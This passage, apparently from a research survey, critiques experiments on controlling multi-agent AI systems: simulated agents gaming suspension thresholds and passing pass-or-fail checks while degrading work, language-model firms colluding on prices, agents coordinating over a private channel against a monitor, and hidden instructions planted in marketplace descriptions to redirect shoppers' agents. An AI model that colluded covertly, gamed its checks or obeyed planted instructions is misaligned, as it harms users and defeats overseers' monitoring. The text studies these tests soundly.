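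In the red team scenario, half of the eight agents are hostile. They exploit the others early on, then the safety mechanisms stop all interactions for the later periods. Average toxicity is only 0.308, close to the baseline, because it covers only interactions before the collapse. *SWARM* puts the tipping point for collapse between 37.5% and 50% hostile agents. In a market of eight agents, that is the difference between three hostile agents and four, so it is weak evidence about larger populations.

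Threshold dancers try to behave just well enough to avoid suspension. Their scenario had the highest welfare and failed the developers' success criteria in all five runs because of its toxicity. The developers conclude that a fixed cut-off is easy to exploit and that graded measures work better. This is plausible, but the scenario did not include a graded penalty for comparison. It also had the loosest suspension rule of any scenario that had one. (The developers describe the dancers as staying just below a toxicity of about 0.35, but the listed threshold is 0.80.)

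A separate simulation gives better support for graded measures. One agent gradually lowered the quality of its work over 579 interactions and cut its costs by 98%. It passed every pass-or-fail check, but the graded measures detected the decline.

### Changing one setting at a time

The developers also ran five ablations, experiments in which they changed only one setting. These are much better evidence about the controls than the comparison between scenarios.

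| Setting | Values tested | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for harm (ρ) | 0 to 1 | 0.315 throughout | 262 to −67.5 |
| Transaction tax | 0% to 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136 to 72 |
| Audit chance | 0% to 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 112 to 107 |
| Reputation kept each period | 70% to 100% | 0.303 to 0.292 | 108 to 118 |
| Suspension threshold | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
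| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The experiments on taxes, audits and suspensions appear to start from the strict scenario, because they produce exactly the same result at that scenario's settings. They show that at least one of the strict rules improved safety. Tightening the suspension threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 lowered toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300, which is more than random variation between seeds would explain. It also reduced welfare by 26%, so the tighter threshold trades welfare for safety.

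Of the five thresholds tested, 0.35 had the lowest toxicity, so the best value could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.50. At 0.20, welfare fell to 38 and toxicity was no better than with a loose threshold, probably because the rule suspended honest agents. In a separate check of the scoring formula, honest agents had an average p of 0.742, which is a toxicity of about 0.26, above the 0.20 threshold but below 0.35.

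The same check shows how much the best threshold depends on the scoring. With equal weights on the four signals, the average toxicity of honest agents rises to 0.32, which the project's website would class as serious. With 80% of the weight on task progress, it falls to 0.14. The developers consider the scoring robust because honest agents still rank well above adversarial ones, but a fixed threshold depends on the scores themselves, not just their order. These figures are only a rough guide because the check also gives adversarial agents an average p as low as 0.034, which is impossible with the formula and settings above.

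#### Why charging for harm seemed so costly

The charge for harm had by far the largest effect on welfare. The developers conclude that making agents pay in full would be unsustainable at this level of harm. But toxicity was identical at every level of the charge, so the agents probably behaved the same way throughout. Welfare changed because it counts only the agents' own payoffs. It leaves out the harm to outsiders when there is no charge, and counts more of that harm as a cost to the agents as the charge rises.

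The figure of −67.5 also seems to count the harm twice. At a toxicity of 0.315, with the baseline payoffs, an average interaction earns the two agents about 1.06 together and does 0.63 of harm. Subtracting that harm once would leave a profit, but the total turns negative if each agent is charged for all of it. With a 5% tax, which most of the scenarios have, this calculation matches the published figures almost exactly. If each agent is charged for half, the harm counts once and welfare is +97. The project's website also describes a ρ of 0.5 or more as full pricing.

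On this reading, the agents create more value than harm at every charge level. The experiment shows who pays for the harm and gives no reason to think that charging for it would destroy the market.

How SWARM counts welfare also explains what *SWARM* calls the "purity paradox", in which populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones. The website attributes this to how the simulation accounts for harm, and reports that the advantage disappears once ρ reaches 0.5. A tester who omitted harm to outsiders from the total would have concluded that dishonest agents are good for the market.

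The tax results have a similar problem. In SWARM's payoff formulas, nobody receives the tax, so all of it counts as lost, although a real platform could spend the money or give it back. In a companion experiment, a 15% tax lowered welfare by about 15%, from 165.1 to 140.0, which is roughly what the tax would take if the agents behaved exactly as before. The 30% tax in the table lowered welfare by 47%, so it must have had some other effect too, such as reducing the number of interactions.

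### Agents that can respond to a penalty

A control can work by removing a harmful agent or by giving it an incentive to behave better. Scripted agents can test removal, since a suspended agent can't act whatever its script contains. They are a poor test of incentives, because a scripted opportunist that loses money on every bad deal will keep making bad deals if its script includes no other behavior.

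The developers acknowledge that most of their agents treat taxes, suspensions and audits as accounting costs and can't adapt their strategy to them. This probably explains why audits made no difference to toxicity. The developers suggest instead that deterrence might already be at its maximum when audits are rare, or that the penalties might be too small. The first explanation doesn't fit, because toxicity was about the same with no audits at all. The second can't be tested with agents that don't respond to penalties of any size.

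A few scripts do include a reaction. The adaptive adversarial agents behave well after a suspension until their score has recovered, then go back to causing harm. This can test whether a suspension rule is easy to game in that way, but it won't reveal ways around the rule that the programmer didn't think of.

Another companion experiment used learning agents that could improve their work after a rejection, along with an acceptance threshold that adjusted itself. With ρ at 1, toxicity fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137% compared with a fixed threshold. So charging for harm looks much better once agents can respond. But the researchers programmed these agents to be able to improve, so the result shows that a charge can work if agents react in the right way. It doesn't show whether language-model agents would.

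The developers also ran three small trials with language models:

- Agents using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents. Their average payoff was almost the same, at 0.544 compared with 0.551.
- Two Claude 3.5 models took part in 54 simulations in which some prompts told them to behave badly. None of 19 statistical comparisons found a significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons.
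- GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 possible trades in a market with deceptive agents.

The developers see the first trial as evidence that results from scripted agents carry over to language models. The similar payoffs give this some support, but a population that makes eight times as many proposals could put very different demands on an audit or a limit on speed. The second trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, as the developers partly acknowledge. The third fits the economic theory that buyers leave a market when they can't tell good sellers from bad, but the model may just tend to avoid trading, and ruling that out would require a run with honest sellers.

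The three trials show that SWARM can run and score language-model agents. None of them compares the agents with a control on and off, so they don't show whether SWARM's taxes, audits or suspensions work on such agents. The models are also several generations old.

The trials exposed a flaw in the scoring. Agents with explicit safety instructions received slightly higher toxicity scores than others because the software classified their cautious language as uncooperative. A platform that suspended agents based on such a score might remove some of the most careful ones.

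Some evidence suggests that language-model agents treat rules differently than scripted agents do. Emergence AI, a startup, ran five simulated societies for up to 15 days each, four with a single model and one with a mixture. According to Fortune (2026), the company found that over long periods the agents did not follow fixed rules mechanically and began to explore the rules' boundaries. The society run by Claude had no crime, while the one run by Grok had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each single-model society was run only once, so some of that difference could be chance. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a result from scripted agents, or from one model, will hold for another model.

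### AgentCity's planned test of self-government

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a much larger test in which language-model agents write some of the rules. Their design separates three powers: agents propose and vote on rules, software carries them out, and people judge disputes and can freeze agents. The rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, which is a shared record that no single participant controls. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), the working paper behind this model, illustrates it with a case study of settling securities trades across borders.

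Every agent in AgentCity has a registered human owner who has put down a deposit. If the agent misbehaves, the owner can lose part of it. Ruan and Zhang expect owners to keep their agents in line for this reason, and they give a condition for the deterrent to work:

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > profit from cheating

For example, with a 50% chance of detection, a deposit of 100 and a 40% forfeit, the expected loss is 20. An agent that can make 30 by cheating would still profit on average. This kind of deterrence works only on agents or owners that respond to incentives, so most of SWARM's scripts could not test it.

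The main experiment would have 200 agents working on ten projects over 200 rounds. About 60% would be cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% adversarial. There are four arms with ten seeds each:

1. No rules.
2. Rules in the agents' prompts, with nothing to enforce them.
3. Rules that smart contracts enforce.
4. Enforced rules plus deposits, rewards and human judges, whom a program simulates.

All four arms have the same mix of agents, which avoids the main flaw in SWARM's comparison of baseline and strict governance. Like the restaurant test, this one includes both a written-rule arm and an enforced one. At round 100, the tester adds 15 adversarial agents, removes 20 with good reputations and declares one finished project a failure. Combining these shocks tests whether the system can cope with several problems at once, but makes it hard to tell which control helped with which problem.

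Ruan and Zhang wrote down 23 predictions in advance, along with results that would refute them. They predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the projects under the full system and fewer than 40% without rules. A completion rate below 50% would refute the first prediction, and one above 60% would refute the second. Rates from 50% to 80% under the full system, or from 40% to 60% without rules, would be inconclusive.

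The test is designed to detect large effects. With ten seeds per arm, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 standard deviations, but less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. One prediction is that the system will catch at least 80% of groups of five agents that secretly vote together. But the agents in these groups submit identical rankings of the proposals, which makes them as easy to catch as possible. Ruan and Zhang plan to try subtler strategies in an additional analysis.

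*AgentCity* reports no results from these experiments. Ruan and Zhang describe them as in progress, and they had not yet chosen the main language model. They had run only pilots with five agents and mock contracts. They report that the pilots reproduced the basic conflict between individual and shared interests and showed measurable differences between the arms. The pilots show that the software works, but they are not evidence that separating powers makes agents safer. The paper's comparison with earlier systems lists AgentCity's scale as 1,000 agents, but that is the largest population planned for a second experiment.

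Even if the full experiments go well, they will leave the central claim partly untested. The owners and judges are simulated, so the results can't show whether real people would correct their agents after losing a deposit, or how consistently real judges would punish them.

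## Testing penalties for collusion in simulated markets

Simulated markets in which language models run competing firms provide better evidence on penalties than SWARM's scripted agents. Collusion suits this kind of test because an economist can calculate how the firms would behave if they competed and if they acted as a monopoly. Price collusion is also a practical concern, since it has already appeared in Anthropic's experiments with live agents.

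### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms. Economists call collusion without an agreement "tacit collusion", as when the restaurants' agents each stopped cutting booking fees.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, looked for it in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price follows from the total. Their market has two firms and two products, and the price of each product is:

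price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2

Suppose Firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while Firm 2 makes A for 50 and B for 40. The costs are symmetric, so the quantities and prices below apply to both products. The buyers' gain is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Outcome | Units from the low-cost firm | Units from the high-cost firm | Price | Joint profit, both products | Buyers' gain, both products |
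|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.3 | 2,889 | 2,689 |
| Joint monopoly | 60 | 0 | 70 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| Market division with high output | 80 | 5 | 57.5 | 2,875 | 3,613 |
| Joint cut in output, no division | 38 | 22 | 70 | 3,160 | 1,800 |

"Competition" here means the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantities. With many firms, the price would be even lower. The joint monopoly is the outcome that maximizes the two firms' combined profit. Because their costs differ, it requires complete market division, with each firm making only the product that costs it less to make.

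Each firm earns 1,800 per round in the joint monopoly. Firm 1 could earn 2,000 for one round by also making 20 units of B. But if Firm 2 retaliates and the market falls back to competition, Firm 1 earns only 1,444 in every later round. A firm that expects this has a reason not to make its rival's product, even if the two have never communicated.

Market division does not always hurt buyers, though. Lin and colleagues found near-complete division in all ten runs they reported with unequal costs, but the firms often settled on roughly 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the firms produce too much to profit from the division, and buyers are better off because the price is below the competitive level.

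### The public rules and how the software enforces them

*Institutional AI* uses the same kind of market to test a penalty system. The rules are in a public file containing a "governance graph", which lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warning, then fined, then suspended. It can return to active when a penalty expires or through a short rehabilitation state.

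A program called the Oracle turns market data into cases. It applies fixed thresholds, without a language model, to four signals:

- Both firms change their quantities sharply in the same direction.
- The firms' quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates a product.
- A firm concentrates on one product.

A second program, the Controller, applies the penalties and can make only the moves that the graph permits. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed period. Two rounds of improved market structure earn a credit that reduces later penalties.

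The log records every case, penalty and blocked move, and new entries can't overwrite old ones. It also records a digital fingerprint of the rules in force, so an auditor can trace a fine to the rule behind it.

The system relies on a deterrence condition similar to AgentCity's, in which the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least the extra profit from collusion. In the worked example, each firm gains 356 a round from the joint monopoly, and the lowest fine would be 35% of 1,800, or 630. For that fine alone to meet the condition, the chance of a penalty would have to be at least 56% a round.

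### How concentration becomes a collusion tier

The score combines two measures. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures how far one firm dominates a product:

HHI = (Firm 1's share)² + (Firm 2's share)²

It is 0.5 if the firms split a product equally and 1 if one firm makes all of it. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how far a firm specialises:

CV = standard deviation of the firm's quantities ÷ their average

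With two products, it is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. The researchers then calculate how far each measure exceeds its value under competition:

excess = (observed value − competitive value) ÷ competitive value

They use the higher of the two firms' CV excesses to assign a tier.

| Tier | CV excess | | HHI excess | Or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 0 or less | and | 0 or less | |
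| 1, mild | Above 0 | or | Above 0 | |
| 2, moderate | Above 25% | or | Above 15% | |
| 3, strong | Above 75% | or | Above 50% | CV above 50% and HHI above 30% |
| 4, severe | Above 150% | or | Above 80% | CV above 100% and HHI above 50% |

The worked example gives these scores:

| Outcome | HHI | HHI excess | CV | CV excess | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.537 | 0% | 0.273 | 0% | 0 |
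| Joint monopoly | 1.000 | 86% | 1.000 | 267% | 4 |
| Market division with high output | 0.889 | 66% | 0.882 | 224% | 4 |
| Joint cut in output, no division | 0.536 | −0.3% | 0.267 | −2% | 0 |

So a market's tier can be a very poor measure of harm. The market with the lowest price falls in the tier for severe collusion, while a market where buyers pay the full monopoly price falls in the tier for no evidence of collusion.

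### Three arms and 90 runs in each

The experiment has the three arms described earlier for the restaurant test: no governance, a written prohibition and enforced penalties. In three of the six model configurations, both firms run the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three they run different models. In each arm, every configuration ran five times in each of three batches, for a total of 90 runs.

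| Measure | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean HHI excess | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Mean of the higher CV excess | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Mean joint profit over a run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced penalties lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. With each configuration treated as one observation, the p-value is 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

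The penalty system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, but no arm of the experiment used firms known to be competing, so the experiment can't measure how often the system fines firms that aren't colluding.

These results are good evidence that the penalty system reduced market division, but weaker evidence that the fines caused the reduction. Firms in the third arm received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties so far and advice to diversify across products, instead of the written prohibition given to firms in the second arm. This repeated, specific advice could explain some of the improvement. A fourth arm with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

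### What the tier leaves out

The Oracle uses HHI and CV to open cases, and the researchers use the same measures to score the result. A firm can therefore reduce both its fines and its tier by spreading production across both products, whatever happens to prices. The researchers also chose the penalty settings by testing which ones reduced severe tiers. They collected the final results in new runs after fixing the settings, which helps rule out settings that worked only by chance but would not correct for a bad measure.

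Assuming the costs in the worked example, the average HHI under enforced penalties was about 0.63. A market's HHI must be 0.65 or lower before a firm can earn relief. The two figures may be close by coincidence, since individual runs varied a lot, but one would also expect this result if firms diversified just enough to satisfy the rule.

The joint cut in output shows how firms could collude without being detected by either the Oracle or the score. Each firm cuts its output of both products by about 18%, which raises the price from 63.3 to 70 and each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,580. The shares hardly change, so neither HHI nor CV rises. The Oracle might detect a sharp cut by both firms in one round, but small steps could stay below its threshold. There is no evidence that the models did this.

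The published results omit prices and consumer welfare, so they can't rule it out either. They do include a "profit excess" of 26.6 for ungoverned firms, but this figure matches the joint profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit from a single round, minus one. The ungoverned firms therefore earned as much in a whole run as competing firms would in 27.6 rounds. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, and those of Lin and colleagues lasted 50. If the runs had 28 rounds or more, the ungoverned firms earned less than competing firms would have, perhaps because they divided the market and overproduced. In that case, a penalty for market division might raise prices.

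Lower profits under enforced penalties don't show how the penalties affected buyers, because the fines themselves reduce profit. The researchers could check this fairly easily, since they saved the prices and quantities from every round.

They acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and propose looking for loopholes and revising the public rules as they find them. That would help with loopholes that show up in the score. Because a joint cut in output would not show up in the score, the revised test would also need to measure prices.

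#### From two firms to many

The researchers also list as limitations that the market has only two firms and no contracts, private information, or firms entering or leaving. Collusion is usually easiest with two firms. Suppose several identical firms make one product at a cost of 40 a unit, under the same price rule, and share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that cheats can raise its profit for that round by 12.5% if there are two firms, and triple it if there are ten. A penalty might therefore be less necessary in a large market, where collusion is harder to sustain.

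The detector would also need new thresholds for markets with more firms. If ten firms with equal shares jointly restricted output, the HHI would be 0.1, far below the limit of 0.65. Success with two firms is therefore weak evidence that the same rules would catch collusion among ten.

A related position paper, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), defends simple markets as test environments. It argues that real markets have features that make coordination easier, such as stable competitors and predictable demand, so agents that collude in a simple simulation would probably collude in real markets too. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that a penalty calibrated in the simulation would still work in a real market.

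### Penalties in markets where firms set prices

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a penalty that depends directly on prices. Two firms, both run by DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices for 300 rounds. The competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Garra measures where the average price lies between them:

collusion index = (average price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price)

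An index of 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. The penalty rises with a firm's accumulated overcharging and with the chance of detection, which rises with the market price. Firms don't know the formula and see only their profit after the penalty.

| Arm | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.730 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.582 | 0.24 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 |

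These figures are for a prompt that told firms not to undermine profitability. With another prompt, which said that lower prices sell more, the average price was already below the competitive one, so the penalty had nothing to prevent. Garra also tested adding a third seller with random prices, and this lowered prices more than the penalty did. But adding a seller changes the market itself, and some of the drop is ordinary competition.

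Each condition had only seven runs, and Garra calls the results exploratory. Still, they suggest that a penalty can reduce prices as well as market division. To calculate the penalty, however, the regulator needs to know the competitive price, which can be derived from the demand formula in a simulation but not in a real market, where nobody knows that formula.

Fines had less effect in the position paper. Its experiment used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to play two competing firms and a "Warden" that fined them. Over 20 runs, the average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641, well within the margin of error. The fines were generally a few percent of profit, compared with 35% or more in *Institutional AI*, which could explain much of the difference in results. The two studies also used different models and types of market.

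The paper shows how a profit measure can mislead. Instructing the firms to avoid collusion lowered their profit from 44% to 19% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, but the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900. The firms had set prices so badly that they earned less and buyers paid more. Such instructions worked better in further tests with GPT-5.4, so a result about written rules for one model may not apply to another.

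### High prices without a cartel

Even a reliable price measure can't show why prices are high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to a firm's price cut in a way that makes it unprofitable. They test for this by copying a running market and forcing one firm in the copy to change its behaviour for one round. Both versions use the same random seeds, so apart from some noise in the models, any later difference between them should come from the forced change.

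For example, if both firms charge 1.81, the test might lower one firm's price to 1.63 in the copy. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has fully matched the cut. Even a firm that only maximises its current profit would normally match part of a cut, so Tran and Yu compare the rival's response with that of such a firm.

They used this test on small language models they had trained as pricing agents. One had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 96% of the extra profit available from a monopoly, so profits alone could not distinguish them. But the first model ignored a rival's price cut, while the second matched it in full. Only the second pair was enforcing its high prices, and this enforcement appeared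 in only four of nine training runs.

Of the nine language models that set prices without such training, only one punished price cuts. Most cartel-like outcomes came from fixed habits, such as reacting to the currency's scale instead of the market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) discusses another possible cause, correlated mistakes by firms that learn at the same time.

Some models may trade above the competitive price because they are poor traders, not because they are colluding. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and none of the three models they tested fully reached the competitive outcome. With GPT-5.4 mini, average prices started at $2.33 and ended at $2.13, still above the competitive price of $2.00. A tester who assumed that honest agents would trade at $2.00 might have mistaken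 these higher prices for collusion.

The right control depends on why prices are high. A fine may break up a cartel by making it unprofitable, but a firm that ignores its market may also ignore the fine. Buyers pay too much in either case, so a test should measure both prices and the response to a forced price cut.

### Colosseum and collusion within a team

Collusion can also happen among agents that are supposed to cooperate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study teams of agents that schedule meetings, assign software tasks or move patients and supplies between hospitals. Each task has a scoring formula, so the researchers can compare a team's score with the best possible joint score or with the score from a normal run. They define collusion as coordination by a group within the team that lowers the team's score by at least a set amount relative to the chosen baseline.

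As with ORBIT's regret, poor coordination by honest agents can cause the same loss, so they also measure whether the suspected group gained an advantage. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. This is the agent's individual regret, and the group's advantage is:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the group

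This measure can miss successful collusion. If two colluding agents take the best tasks and the others do as well as they can with the remaining tasks, no agent has any regret and the advantage is zero.

A language model separately reads the agents' messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for collusion. Agents may plan to collude and then fail, or benefit their group without saying anything suspicious. A test based only on messages would count the first case as harm and miss the second.

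#### What a private channel changed

In the main experiment, two agents got a private channel but no instruction to collude. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models with ten random seeds each and compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. The group's advantage increased for 11 of the 19 models, which they count as evidence of collusion in actions. But if the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall for each model, it would rise for 11 or more models about 32% of the time.

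The researchers' own statistical test supports this more cautious reading. The channel reliably raised the collusion score for the agents' messages, by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The agents' advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval of −0.52 to 1.19 includes zero, so the test does not show that they gained from the channel. A follow-up with 50 seeds did find an advantage for GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers had picked that model because of its high initial result.

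Some of the suspicious talk may also be harmless. In one published example, an agent uses the private channel to suggest that the two agents avoid duplicating tasks, which is ordinary teamwork. The researchers also note that the private channel gives agents more room to communicate, so the test can't fully separate the effects of secrecy from those of extra communication.

When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, their advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Success also depended on the agents' roles. In the hospital task, groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than groups of ordinary departments.

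Nakamura and colleagues then tested a system-level control. A monitor read the private channel and reported any private coordination over tasks to the whole team. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, the monitor cut the agents' average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The reduction was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain (95% interval 0.71 to 6.06). Because the monitor's instructions also cover harmless coordination, a fair test would also count how often it reports agents that are only avoiding duplicate work.

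### What each design can detect

| Design | What it measures | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Institutional AI* | Concentration and specialisation | Firms dividing products between them | Joint cuts in output with normal market shares |
| Garra | Prices relative to competition and monopoly | High prices, whatever their cause | Whether firms collude or just price badly |
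| Tran and Yu | Responses to a forced change | Whether retaliation sustains high prices | Harm from high prices that nobody enforces |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Lost team value, group advantage and messages | Plans without action, and some gains without suspicious messages | Groups the tester hasn't identified, and effects that build up over many rounds |

A stronger test of penalties could combine the first three designs. The tester would run the Cournot market with the notices alone and with both notices and fines, and measure prices and buyers' gains as well as concentration. In copies of both markets, the tester would then force one firm to increase its output and see whether the other retaliates. If the fines made firms diversify but didn't change prices or retaliation, the tier would improve even though buyers still paid too much.

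## Simulated marketplaces and networks of website agents

Firms in the Cournot market choose only how much to produce, but a customer's agent in a marketplace has to find sellers, check their claims, compare offers and pay. Controls can act at any of these steps. Three recent environments cover different parts of this process: a market that runs through a central server, a network of 100 websites, and an online shop where sellers can lie about quality.

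### One purchase in Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe free software from Microsoft in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. Suppose a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The purchase goes like this:

1. Every agent registers with the server under a name and a description.
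2. The customer's agent searches for flautas and gets a list of restaurants.
3. It messages some of them to ask about the seating and the music.
4. The restaurants' agents reply and send formal offers, each with items and a price.
5. The customer's agent accepts one offer by paying for it.

The software then scores the purchase:

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the restaurant provides everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22. A customer who asked for flautas and music gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant that provides both, but loses $10 by paying the same price at one without music.

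An experimenter can change the models, the search method, the number of search results, the businesses' descriptions, and the order in which results and offers appear. They can also add actions, such as refunds or ratings, without rebuilding the agents. Every search, message and payment goes through the server, so the server is a natural place for a control. The published experiments include no reputation system, and the agents don't learn from earlier purchases.

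### Search results and manipulation

The experiments used fictional contractors and Mexican restaurants, in markets of either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

One experiment compared a text search, for which the agent writes its own query, with a "perfect" search that returns the three businesses that best match the request. With the text search, the stronger models did better than a customer who buys the cheapest matching dish without checking the amenities. With the perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total welfare. For these two models, most of the lost welfare came from the search, which the market's owner controls, rather than from the conversations or the final choice.

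Longer lists of results made customers worse off. When the text search returned 100 results instead of three, total welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. The experiment varied the length of the list and not the number of agents, although Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a sharp fall in performance with scale. The result suggests that limiting search results could help customers, at least with these models, which are all more than a year old.

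The manipulation experiments added false or hostile text to a business's description: a fake award, invented reviews, a warning that rivals cause food poisoning, or one of two hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most attempts, but the stronger hidden instruction raised the manipulative restaurant's average to 1.6 of a possible three payments. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often directed every payment to the manipulative restaurant. A tester could use the same attacks to evaluate a filter that removes instructions from descriptions, or a rule that businesses may list only awards the platform has verified. The weaker models would suit these tests better because more of the attacks succeed against them.

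### The advantage of answering first

The largest bias was toward the first offer. When three businesses made offers, customers' agents accepted the first 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smallest, at 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

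They conclude that businesses would gain more from faster replies than from better products. That may well be true, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the ratio makes it seem. In the companion test of list position, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer and saved time. A test of the harm needs offers that differ, with the best one sometimes arriving last.

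One possible control is for the server to hold all offers for a request until a deadline and then release them together in random order. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. In a hypothetical example, three restaurants offer the same meal for $18, $21 and $24, and chance decides which answers first.

| How offers arrive and what the agent does | Average price paid | Sales that go to the fastest restaurant |
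|---|---|---|
| One at a time, and the agent takes the first | $21 | 100% |
| Together, and the agent compares them | $18 | 33% |
| Together, and the agent takes the top one | $21 | 33% |

In the last row, the control ends competition on speed but saves customers no money, so the tester has to measure both the price and the fastest restaurant's share of sales. The stronger models chose each of the three positions in a list of search results about equally often, which gives some reason to expect the better result.

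The test would also need a written-rule arm, in which the prompt tells agents to wait for three offers and the server does not hold back any offers. In the hostile version, a restaurant could put its price in an ordinary message, which the server delivers immediately, and ask the customer's agent to wait for its formal offer. The tester should count abandoned purchases, since every customer now has to wait for the deadline.

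### AgentWebBench and its 100 website agents

Every agent in Magentic Marketplace depends on one server. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, models a web in which each site's content can be reached only by asking that site's agent. The benchmark has 100 websites with a total of 18.4 million documents from a 2022 copy of the web. A user's agent reads short descriptions of the sites, decides which site agents to ask, and combines their answers.

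The four tasks are finding relevant pages (354 queries), recommending pages from a browsing history (281), answering short questions (53) and writing research reports (331). Zhong and colleagues tested seven models on these tasks and compared the results with those of a central search over all the documents. The table shows four of the models. "Pages found" is the share of the known relevant pages that appeared in the top five results.

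| Model | Pages found, central search | Pages found, site agents | Questions right, central search | Questions right, site agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 29.9% | 18.9% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.2% | 41.2% | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 51.7% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 58.5% | 60.4% | 67.9% |

At finding pages, the site agents did worse than the central search with every model, but the gap shrank from 25 percentage points with the weakest model to about five with the strongest. Every method scored near zero on recommendation. On short questions, the site agents did better than the central search with four of the seven models. There were only 53 questions, however, and Gemini's lead was 36 correct answers to 32. Gemini got the same score (67.9%) when it chose the sites itself and searched them directly, without site agents, so the conversation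 between agents probably didn't produce its lead.

These comparisons suggest that if websites closed their content to shared search engines and answered only through their own agents, users would lose a good deal with weak models and rather little with strong ones. But the researchers ran all the site agents, and none had anything to sell. A real site might steer users towards its own products, so the measured loss is more like a lower bound.

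Zhong and colleagues also counted which sites the research reports cited, as a proxy for traffic. With Gemini and site agents, about a quarter of citations went to Wikipedia, and the average report cited 4.0 sources, compared with 8.2 under the central search. Much of this seems to come from how the user's agent picks sites. Citations also moved towards Wikipedia and academic publishers when the agent picked sites from their descriptions and searched them directly, but towards news outlets such as the *New York Times* and *Forbes* when software picked sites by their textual similarity to the query.

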